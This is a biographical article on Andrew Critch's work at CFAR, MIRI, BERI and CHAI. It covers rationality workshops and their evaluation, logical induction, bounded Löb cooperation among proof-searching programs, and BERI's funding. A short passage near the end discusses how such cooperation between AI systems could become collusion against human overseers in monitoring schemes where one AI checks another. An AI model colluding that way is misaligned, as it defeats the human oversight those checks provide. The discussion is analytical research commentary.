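# Andrew Critch from the Center for Applied Rationality to BERI and CHAI

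## Cofounding and teaching at the Center for Applied Rationality

Andrew Critch is a Canadian mathematician who has worked since 2012 mainly on existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. His chief concern is advanced artificial intelligence. He has worked on it at four organisations, and each move makes most sense as an attempt to supply something he thought the effort lacked: people who reason well, foundational research, practical support for academics, or study of many AI systems and many people together.

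Critch gives the outline of his career on his website, and most of the months come from Critch's *Resume* (2016):

- 2008 to May 2013: a PhD in mathematics at UC Berkeley, begun in algebraic geometry and finished in algebraic statistics.
- 2012 to April 2014: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops of several days.
- April 2014 to August 2015: Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, as an algorithmic stock trader.
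- September 2015 to 2017: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit then doing mathematical research on making highly capable AI safe.
- 2017: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit he founded to give researchers staff, services and sometimes money.
- February 2017 onwards: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the research centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched at UC Berkeley in 2016.

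Critch worked full-time at CHAI until 2021. By spring 2022 he was running a company, Encultured AI, and spending about a day a week at the university.

### From a minicamp to a nonprofit

CFAR grew out of a frustration at MIRI, whose cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work on the problem. The organisers held a "minicamp" from 28 May to 4 June, and its full title mentioned both rationality and existential risk. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the articles of incorporation to 18 July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation. The CFAR name became public in May 2012, and the organisation legally adopted it on 10 July.

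CFAR's *Mission* page lists its founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Critch. Critch was still a doctoral student when he spoke at CFAR events in May, June and July 2012. That August he helped found and teach the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for mathematically able high-school students, which first ran from 6 to 13 August. SPARC continued for years after he stopped working full-time at CFAR. In May 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 over two years, according to its *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016).

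Critch got involved because of AI. When he raised the subject with machine-learning colleagues in those years, they would ask whether a superintelligent machine wouldn't simply realise that harming people was wrong. He wrote in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs* (2015) that, because good discussion was a long way off, he had helped start CFAR "to bring high-impact people together who cared about the world" and who would reason very carefully about what it needed most.

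There was a good case for starting there. Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, estimates that the whole AI-risk workforce in 2008 was perhaps five full-time equivalents. In a field that small, where nobody was sure which research would matter, one careful thinker who changed careers could found an institute or start a line of work that would otherwise not exist. Better reasoning would also remain useful if the first guess about the danger turned out to be wrong.

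Critch's title was cofounder and curriculum developer, but he also served as chief marketing officer. With Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia he made the Credence Game (2012), which trains players to calibrate their confidence, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. In the 2012–13 academic year he was lead curriculum developer for Sense, Sensibility, and Science, a Berkeley course, under the physicist Saul Perlmutter and two colleagues. After his PhD he worked 60 hours a week at CFAR. In September 2013 he took leave from a three-year research post he had won at the Mathematical Biosciences Institute in Columbus, Ohio, to keep building CFAR. He did this until April 2014, when he moved to New York to trade stocks.

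### What Critch thought could be taught

The fullest account of Critch's teaching came a decade later in *CFAR Takeaways* (Arnold, 2024), a write-up of a conversation Arnold had with him while designing a rationality course. Arnold paraphrases Critch from rough notes and warns that some phrasings may not match what Critch meant.

Critch was most surprised by how badly people handle numbers, and how rarely even numerate people apply them to their own lives. In his view, rationality is nearly hopeless without scope sensitivity, which means responding more strongly to bigger things, and scope sensitivity is nearly hopeless without numeracy. When he noticed an annoyance, he would ask how many minutes it would take up that day and on how many days it would recur.

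Something that wastes ten minutes a day wastes about 60 hours a year (10 × 365 = 3,650 minutes). A person who spent a working week permanently eliminating it would recover that time within a year, after 240 days for a 40-hour week or 360 days for the 60 hours Critch was working. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Arnold posted the notes, had tried this kind of trade and could not reliably recover the time. The calculation also treats all hours as interchangeable, but people may be short of attention rather than time.

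Critch mostly failed to teach numeracy. He kept hoping to find a small obstacle he could remove, for example by getting people to use paper or to round everything to 1, 10, 30 or 100. Comparisons with familiar objects showed a little promise. For example, a 1-in-50 chance is about the chance of drawing a particular card from a shuffled deck.

He was far more enthusiastic about the "inner simulator". Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Critch had assumed that intuitions came unprompted, like a sudden suspicion that somebody is cheating. The technique is to consult intuition on purpose. A person pictures a plan under way and notices what they actually expect to happen. If they expect it to fail, they ask what went wrong, fix that part of the plan and picture it again, until they expect it to work. Critch told Arnold that this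 had helped with everything in life.

In goal factoring, a person breaks an activity or plan into the separate goals it serves and looks for better ways to meet each one. An early version of the class opened with two questions about anything a person does continually: does it bother me, and is it a problem? The instructor told students that the exercise was not for things that bothered them without being problems. Critch thought this too obvious to be worth a minute of class time. At the next session, the instructor asked who ever considers just getting over something that bothers them, and about a tenth of the room raised a hand.

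Arnold also asked for the twenty or so abilities that Critch had once said a generally competent person needs. The improvised list runs from reading, writing, logic and numeracy through several kinds of memory, impulse control, sustained attention, empathy and a sense of boundaries to being able to go to sleep. One entry is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence, and Critch wanted it in odds form because that takes fewer mental steps:

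posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an applicant gives a grant proposal a 20% chance of being accepted, which is odds of 1:4. The funder then asks for a detailed budget. Funders do this with 90% of the proposals they later accept and 30% of those they reject, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The usual probability form gives the same answer, but the applicant has to compute 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.3, add them, and divide the first product by the sum, which few people can do in their heads during a conversation.

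According to Arnold's reconstruction, written some months after the talk, Critch hoped to find people who already had about 17 of the 19 abilities and teach them the other two. He did not expect a course to take anyone from none to all of them. The workshop fee of around $4,000 helped to find these people, since those who thought it a good deal probably had most of the abilities already. Commenters objected that this filter excludes an unknown number of equally able people who lack the money. Arnold agreed that it would not work for college students, the group he most wanted to reach, but thought that such a programme could only ever help a small number of people well. Another reader asked why CFAR alumni never talked about learning numeracy if it mattered so much. The reply was that CFAR had built its workshops around four days, which is too short for anyone to learn numeracy.

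### Salamon's objection

Of the surprises Critch reported, the one that caused the most trouble was that many people barely seemed to want anything. He had assumed that they wanted things and did not know how to get them.

Salamon discussed this in the comments on *CFAR Takeaways*. Her original method at CFAR, which produced the inner-simulator exercise, was to interview someone formidable, work out which mental processes they used, and turn those into procedures that anyone could run on purpose, even for a goal they did not care about. She now thinks this was a mistake and would start with what people want. A child who suddenly sees from a rectangle why 2 × 3 must equal 3 × 2 can go on to judge new mathematics, while a pupil drilled in the rule can only get the sums right. Techniques copied from people who care deeply may likewise reproduce their effectiveness without their discernment,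 and a capable person can then efficiently do something that nobody who was awake and caring would choose.

Salamon's example came from SPARC, where she once led the students through a technique that required picking a goal. Nearly all picked something like starting homework earlier. They had been finishing it at the last minute and doing recreational mathematics in the meantime. Salamon doubted that any of them wanted to change that, and the goal sounded to her like something they had picked up from the adults around them. She feared that adults without wants of their own could similarly learn to look as if they cared about AI risk.

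One commenter thought there was little to explain. In this view, most people are a bundle of impulses with fairly basic wants, any sort of agency is rare among animals, and the unusually driven people who start rationality organisations mistake themselves for the norm. Salamon replied by asking whose wants the training would then serve. She added that the children on her street when she was eight had shown more wanting than many CFAR participants, which suggested to her that adult life had suppressed something. Another reader wanted trainees to leave knowing that they do not yet know what they want, and to gather resources and avoid irreversible harm in the meantime. Someone else objected that people often discover what they want by pursuing a guess, and that added doubt could keep them from trying. A commenter also defended numeracy, arguing that a person who cannot feel the difference between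 small and large stakes cannot redirect their life when something large comes along.

All the evidence here is anecdotal, but Critch's observation supports Salamon's view more than his own. Critch's plan to teach the missing skills to people who already have 17 of the 19 depends on those people having goals, and wanting things is not one of the 19 skills.

### Measuring the workshops

CFAR tried to find out whether its teaching worked. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) surveyed people about a week before a workshop and again roughly a year later. The workshops ran from February 2014 to April 2015, so most of them came after Critch had left for New York, though they drew on a curriculum he had helped to build. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The study had no control group. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but Keys judged that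 repeating it would be too burdensome because CFAR would have to find willing participants and turn them away for a year.

Keys expressed each change as d, the average shift divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. With a d of 0.3, an average participant would move from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the pre-workshop scores.

| Measure | Change after a year (d) | Significant at 5% |
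|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | yes |
| Disjunctive reasoning | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
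| Use of conversations to improve | 0.02 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

The results were weakest on reasoning itself. Keys tested calibration, anchoring and framing, but participants showed no significant bias on any of the three before the workshop, so the survey could not detect an improvement. The remaining test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. The share who got it right rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce with this few people. None of the reported measures tested scope sensitivity, which Critch considered indispensable.

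Keys advised putting less weight on the self-report items about planning for obstacles and about emotions, which showed the two biggest effects in the table. A workshop that praises planning for obstacles also teaches people which answer sounds good. Dropouts seem to be a smaller problem. Extra follow-up raised the response rate to 88% for the last two workshops, and the average effect for those groups matched that of the whole sample. Ordinary maturing doesn't explain much either, since conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age.

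Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the improvement. People may sign up for a self-improvement course when life feels stuck, and most of them would feel less stuck a year later without any course. Keys noted that many had signed up months ahead. Keys also polled five CFAR staff, who guessed on average that participants arrive slightly above their usual level, but five guesses can't replace a control group. The study makes it likely that people came away more satisfied and better organised, but it doesn't show whether they reasoned any better.

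### Recruiting for AI safety

CFAR's stronger claim was about where its alumni went. In its *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017), several MIRI researchers estimated what would have happened without CFAR. Benya Fallenstein, MIRI's first major hire after it turned to technical research, had felt unable to leave a doctoral programme, and used goal factoring to find that the obstacles could be fixed. Jessica Taylor put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI at between 10% and 50%. Scott Garrabrant thought he would most likely have joined half a year later. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR had raised his chance of joining from about 30% to 60%.

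Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on existential risk, were also alumni. Its conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought leading AI researchers together with safety researchers and led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk. Max Tegmark, one of the founders, called CFAR "instrumental" in the institute's creation. If that is even partly right, this case may matter more than everything in the survey, and it closely matches what Critch had hoped for.

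CFAR's *2017 Impact Report*, published at the end of the year, gave a wider count. CFAR's own staff judged that 159 of 894 alumni had moved to a substantially better, high-impact path with significant help from CFAR, though about half the alumni never answered the survey. Of the 159, 15 had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical AI safety career but did not yet have a job in the field. Staff also wrote profiles of 22 especially promising alumni, 12 of whom worked on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. So CFAR seems mainly to have sped up the progress of people who were already leaning towards AI safety, and sometimes to have helped them commit to it. This was quite valuable in a field of a few dozen researchers, though less valuable than creating new ones.

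Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 over two years for CFAR in July 2016, despite misgivings. It wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected of grantees. It accepted that a CFAR-run summer programme had found researchers for MIRI. But between making the decision and publishing the page, it finished its own evaluation of MIRI and now put a substantially lower value on those recruits. This doubt was more basic than the one about management, because the value of CFAR's recruiting depends on the value of the jobs it fills. Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mostly attract people with no background in machine learning. By its next general grant, of $1 million in January 2018, it found that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement.

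### The restart of 2025

In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year of operating costs, though in 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $700,000 for SPARC. The pandemic soon stopped CFAR's workshops, of which it had run about 60 since 2012. CFAR then "declared narrative bankruptcy", in the words of its *About* (2025), and did little in public for five years apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022.

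Salamon has since said what she thinks went wrong at CFAR. She was frightened about AI all the time, and she ranked guests by whether they might do safety research, give money or spread the culture. Staff worked exhausting hours. Participants came expecting someone to make them more rational, and instructors claimed more authority than they had earned. Most of the donations came from people worried about AI, who gave largely because CFAR recruited for MIRI. Her harsh criticism applies to the founding idea as well as its execution, because Critch had wanted CFAR to gather people by their likely impact.

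The new version of CFAR does not aim to recruit for AI safety. Its instructors all work part-time, and it calls itself "A Center for Applied Rationality" to avoid implying that it is the only one. In June 2025, Davis Kingsley and several other instructors tried out a short programme at a summer camp. Kingsley describes it in *New CFAR Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) as a mix of CFAR material and new content. Two full pilots, announced in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), followed in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two-thirds of the teaching is the old material, including the inner simulator.

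Most of the people Salamon heard from were pleased by the return, but Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote the CFAR handbook, strongly criticized it. CFAR is short of money without its old pitch to donors. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and at the end of 2025 CFAR had enough cash for roughly four months. If the new approach cannot cover its costs, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than go back to the old one. CFAR was still operating the following summer, when Kingsley and pregreene (2026), in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another session in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October.

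## Research at MIRI, 2015 to 2017

Critch started at MIRI on 1 September 2015 as its fifth research fellow. When announcing his appointment, MIRI (2015) praised his mathematics and his "knack for explaining complex ideas", and hoped his enthusiasm would help interest AI researchers in its work.

MIRI mostly studied mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner would behave, such as what probability it should give to a mathematical claim it has not had time to check. It called this work agent foundations. In its winter fundraising appeal, MIRI (2015) argued that designers would need answers to such questions to make advanced AI stable and transparent and to give it the right goals. The more inventively a machine pursues a goal, the harder it is to foresee what it will do, and testing may not reveal the faults of a system more capable than its testers. There is therefore a case for working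 out the theory before anyone can build such a system, even though smarter-than-human AI might be 50 years or more away.

### Critch's case for a larger MIRI

In December 2015, Critch wrote an essay that explained why he had helped start CFAR but mainly argued for donating to MIRI. AI safety had become respectable after the Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's $10 million. When researchers asked Critch about his work at that month's NIPS, a machine-learning conference with over 4,000 attendees, more than half the time they replied that it would soon be very important.

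Critch worried that the new safety funding would pay for research that would have happened anyway, since academics usually know what they want to study before they apply for a grant and describe it to suit whichever programme is open. In that case, AI safety could turn out to be a passing fad. He also thought that machine-learning researchers were in "maker-mode", meaning that they would try to solve a safety problem once somebody had pointed it out. MIRI's researchers were in "breaker-mode", meaning that they looked for ways a proposed solution could fail, as computer security experts do. This was how they had noticed the problems in the first place. Critch feared that unless MIRI grew with the field, others would copy its 2014 list of problems without the self-criticism that had produced the list.

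His main evidence was a five-hour discussion a few days earlier about which problems MIRI should work on. Benya Fallenstein had started it with him, and Jessica Taylor and Scott Garrabrant soon joined in. They asked how many safety applications each problem had, how direct those applications were, and whether mainstream research was likely to neglect the problem. Critch estimated that fewer than a dozen people in the world worked full-time on AI safety.

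He did not claim that MIRI was irreplaceable. He thought some of the newcomers would probably switch to breaker-mode within five years, but he did not want to lose those years. He was also an employee writing during a MIRI fundraiser with targets from $150,000 to $6 million, and MIRI republished long excerpts from the essay for it. The essay shows that MIRI's staff thought hard about priorities, but it cannot show that they chose the right ones, because the people at the meeting shared most of their assumptions.

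### Open Philanthropy's review

To assess MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy in 2016 examined five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part, and programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The five did not include Critch's own paper on cooperation, but he was a coauthor of one of them, a result called logical induction that MIRI had not yet written up.

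Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to reducing the risk from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, so this objection now looks stronger.

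Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, but decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. One of its reasons for funding MIRI was close to Critch's argument. It wanted some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could go wrong, and thought MIRI might be especially good at this. It also said MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put off mainstream AI researchers, the people MIRI had hoped Critch would win over.

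MIRI (2016) replied on 6 September 2016 that the criticisms were reasonable and mostly matched its own predictions. However, it pointed out that two papers the reviewers had found unimportant had led directly to logical induction, which it considered more significant. MIRI had also changed its strategy since Critch's essay by adding a second research agenda in May 2016, on safe systems derived from existing machine-learning methods.

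### Logical induction

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), on which Critch was third author, treats probabilities as market prices instead. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day a slow theorem-prover establishes a few more facts, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

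This condition has many consequences. For example, if the price of a claim swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so a logical inductor's prices must settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument to prove that a logical inductor's beliefs converge. Likewise, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 10 cents for large n, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. The coauthors found an algorithm that meets the condition, but they called it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and its guarantees apply only in the long run.

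Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a more robust case that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. Logical induction did more to address doubts about the quality of MIRI's mathematics than about its relevance.

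### Cooperation by proof

The main result Critch proved on his own at MIRI concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 each | you 0, other 3 |
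| **You defect** | you 3, other 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises your score by 1 point and lowers theirs by 2. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and neither programmer can do better by submitting something else. But if one programmer adds a harmless comment to the code, both programs defect.

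Critch studied a less strict program, FairBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as k is large enough for the short proof needed. It defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

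The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots play each other, but both cooperate once k is large enough. For one to cooperate, it has to find a proof that the other cooperates, which depends on the other finding a proof about the first, and so on. Neither program has an instruction that lets it go first, so it looks as though both searches will run out and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 95% of some 100 computer science graduate students and faculty also predicted defection.

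The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Here P is "both FairBots cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can see that if P has a short enough proof, both searches will succeed and P will come true. The theorem then supplies the proof. Its own proof uses a sentence, Ψ, that means "if Ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Logicians know how to build self-referring sentences like this in arithmetic. The argument, leaving aside the lengths of proofs, goes as follows:

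1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining the two gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both cooperate, the programs find it and do cooperate.
3. So if Ψ is provable, both cooperate. But this is exactly what Ψ means, so we have just proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, both FairBots cooperate.

### What the bounded theorem added

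Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already published this result for programs that can search through proofs of any length, and they credited the first proof to Vladimir Slepnev. No physical computer could carry out such a search. They remarked that versions with a length limit would work too, because logicians knew of bounded forms of Löb's theorem. Critch stated and proved a form that fits these programs. If □ₖ p(k) stands for "p(k) has a proof of at most k characters", the simplest case is:

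*If the system proves that □ₖ p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k.*

The theorem requires a proof system that can represent any computable function, write the number k in roughly log k symbols, and use abbreviations. The length limit also has to grow fast enough, because Step 1 requires the system to prove that a proof exists, and this second proof may be longer than the first. If the second proof needs E(n) characters when the first has n, the limit has to grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because the argument about Ψ is the same for every k except for the number k itself, and writing a billion takes only 30 binary digits. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem-provers, in which case a limit of k characters is enough once k is large.

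A further theorem shows that the two programs can cooperate even if they differ in design, programming language and limit on proof length. They will cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, both limits are large enough, and each search allows somewhat longer proofs when the opponent's code is long.

Barasz and colleagues had expected a result of this kind, and Critch wrote that Paul Christiano's belief in one had strongly influenced his own decision to look for it. But adding limits raised a new problem for PrudentBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues had designed. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits programs that cooperate with everyone, but cooperates with its own copies. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source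 Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) constructed a version with a limit on proof length. Whether two copies of this version cooperate depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, which is an unsolved problem.

The same researchers removed the remaining doubt about whether the theorem holds for FairBot by checking the bounded theorem and FairBot's cooperation with itself in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. The researchers also proved a limit on E instead of assuming one, but their limit, a polynomial of degree 16, is much looser than Critch had expected. It is enough for the theorem, but even ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². Cooperation may start at far smaller values of k, but nobody knows the threshold.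 Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding it as an open problem for mathematicians.

### Costs, secrecy and collusion

Critch returned to these programs at CHAI in the 2022 paper, with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. The programs in the paper search for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order, which is impractical because the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues pointed out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. However, the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so programmers who rely on this shortcut have less freedom to write their programs differently. They give up some of the robustness that made FairBot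 better than a program that recognises only its copies. Another method is to run the opponent's code and respond to what it does. Each program has a small chance of acting without running the other's code, so that two such programs don't simulate each other for ever. According to Levine, supporters of this method consider it more robust than the one based on Löb's theorem.

The results also assume that each side can read the other's real code. FairBot will defect against a program that would cooperate if the program's code is too tangled for FairBot to find the proof in time. Critch and colleagues considered this an advantage because it rewards programs for being easy to understand. They also described a version that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies of this version both cooperate with probability at least 2q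 − 1, or 80% when q is 90%. The programs can act randomly, but they still have to read each other's full code.

Duclaux and colleagues relaxed that requirement in simulations with eight simple programs, each of which knew only the probabilities of facing each opponent. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing an opponent it would normally cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, the programs defected against each other in every equilibrium. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation may therefore not require complete openness, at least among a few toy programs, but a FairBot with partial information is no longer safe from exploitation.

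Critch and his colleagues also wanted to apply the theory to human institutions. Suppose two companies inspect each other's rules and staff, and each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. A signed statement predicting that both will cooperate could then make itself true, without a contract to enforce it. More trusting institutions could instead end up defecting against each other. The program CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default, but two copies with a large k defect against each other, by the same theorem. Critch and his colleagues therefore suggested that institutions about to become more transparent first consider adopting a policy like FairBot's.

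Critch and colleagues argued that game theorists could not yet predict the outcome of even a single game of this kind, and an error in one of their own examples supports this. They gave it as an easy exercise that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" will cooperate with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that for large k the first program defects against everyone. A proof that it defects would make the "if" part false and so prove the whole statement, which would cause the program to defect. Duclaux and colleagues also showed that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, settling a case the 2022 paper had left as a conjecture. The two programs are the same except that the actions are swapped, but Critch and colleagues had doubted an argument from symmetry because the proof-checker inside both programs stays the same.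 Duclaux and colleagues solved this problem by using a proof system in which swapping the actions turns every proof into another of equal length.

It is less clear that cooperation between AI systems is desirable. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to check or argue against another, and Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation there as collusion against the humans in charge. Designers who want AI systems to check one another may therefore have to limit what each can learn about the other, whereas FairBot can cooperate only with programs it can read. This concern does not undercut Critch's original reason for the research. In 2016 he compared the research to Thomas Schelling's use of simple games to study nuclear deterrence, and argued that people should learn how such algorithms behave together before depending on them.

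## Founding BERI to support researchers

In February 2017, the month he joined CHAI, Critch founded BERI, a small charity whose first client was CHAI. In his 2015 essay he had worried that too few researchers looked for flaws in proposed solutions. BERI addressed the more mundane problem that university researchers often could not get practical help when they needed it, even if somebody was willing to pay.

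### What universities are slow to buy

University procedures for hiring and purchasing can take longer than the job itself. The funder Open Philanthropy agreed in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. A small independent charity can hire a contractor with little paperwork and decide for itself what to pay for.

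By Critch's 2015 estimate, the field had fewer than a dozen full-time researchers, so it lost about a twelfth of its research for the day whenever one of them spent the day fixing a website, which a professional could have done faster. BERI argued in its 2017 grant proposal that young academics advance by publishing papers, so they gain little from turning a theoretical algorithm into usable software, while a contractor who hopes to work in industry can show that software to an employer. BERI also hoped that researchers would work better if they felt somebody believed in what they were doing.

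The process began when a researcher brought BERI a specific need. Critch, as executive director, consulted BERI's advisers and asked how much the task would help and whether somebody else would do it anyway. The second question reflected his earlier worry about paying for such work. If BERI accepted the task, it tried out a contractor on a small project, typically for two months, before offering anything longer. It expected to try several people for some roles and budgeted for the extra trials.

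BERI began with small jobs for CHAI. CHAI had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside business hours, when university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student who had built and previously maintained CHAI's website, said the developer usually finished requests the same day and left her more time for research.

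BERI's larger plan was to hire engineers to work with CHAI on virtual-assistant software and related research. A machine-learning engineer was at the top of its list and would release CHAI's code, reproduce published results in a form that CHAI could use, and build working versions of theoretical algorithms. A typesetter and an illustrator for researchers' papers were further down the list.

BERI proposed to judge itself mainly by whether its collaborators felt satisfied and supported. It also offered to show funders, in confidence, estimates of the hours it had saved researchers and the interruptions it had prevented. BERI acknowledged that satisfaction was a useful measure only to the extent that it had chosen the right collaborators. Satisfaction can also mislead because people are usually pleased with free help, even when it costs more than it is worth. The testimonials make it believable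 that BERI saved CHAI time, but BERI collected them for a funding application, and they contain no information about the cost.

### The first money

Critch first asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, for $50,000. According to Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the fund gave $14,838, all it had at the time. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest.

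When BERI applied to Open Philanthropy, it had no full-time staff and about $50,000 available, including $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan. Critch was an unpaid director who wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI, and BERI suggested in its proposal that a deputy might replace him. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, the amount BERI had requested for the next year and a half. BERI had budgeted $162,490 of this for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. The grant did not include a further $245,810 that BERI had suggested for expansion.

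Open Philanthropy later recommended another $250,000 for machine-learning engineers dedicated to CHAI, after conversations with professors and students persuaded it that the engineers could help CHAI make more progress. This is better evidence than the testimonials because a funder familiar with BERI chose to pay for more of the same service.

### From services to grants

BERI soon took on a second task, giving money to other organisations. It announced a grants programme in September 2017, and that December Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, donated about $5 million to it, roughly 12 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Issa Rice compiled the early grants, largely from BERI's own monthly updates, in *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*:

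| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
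| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | A new version of the LessWrong forum |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

The grants total $1,375,000, of which CFAR received $1 million, MIRI $200,000 and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. BERI kept funding MIRI after the last of these grants. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists a total of $1,101,000 from BERI, including any matching funds its donations brought in.

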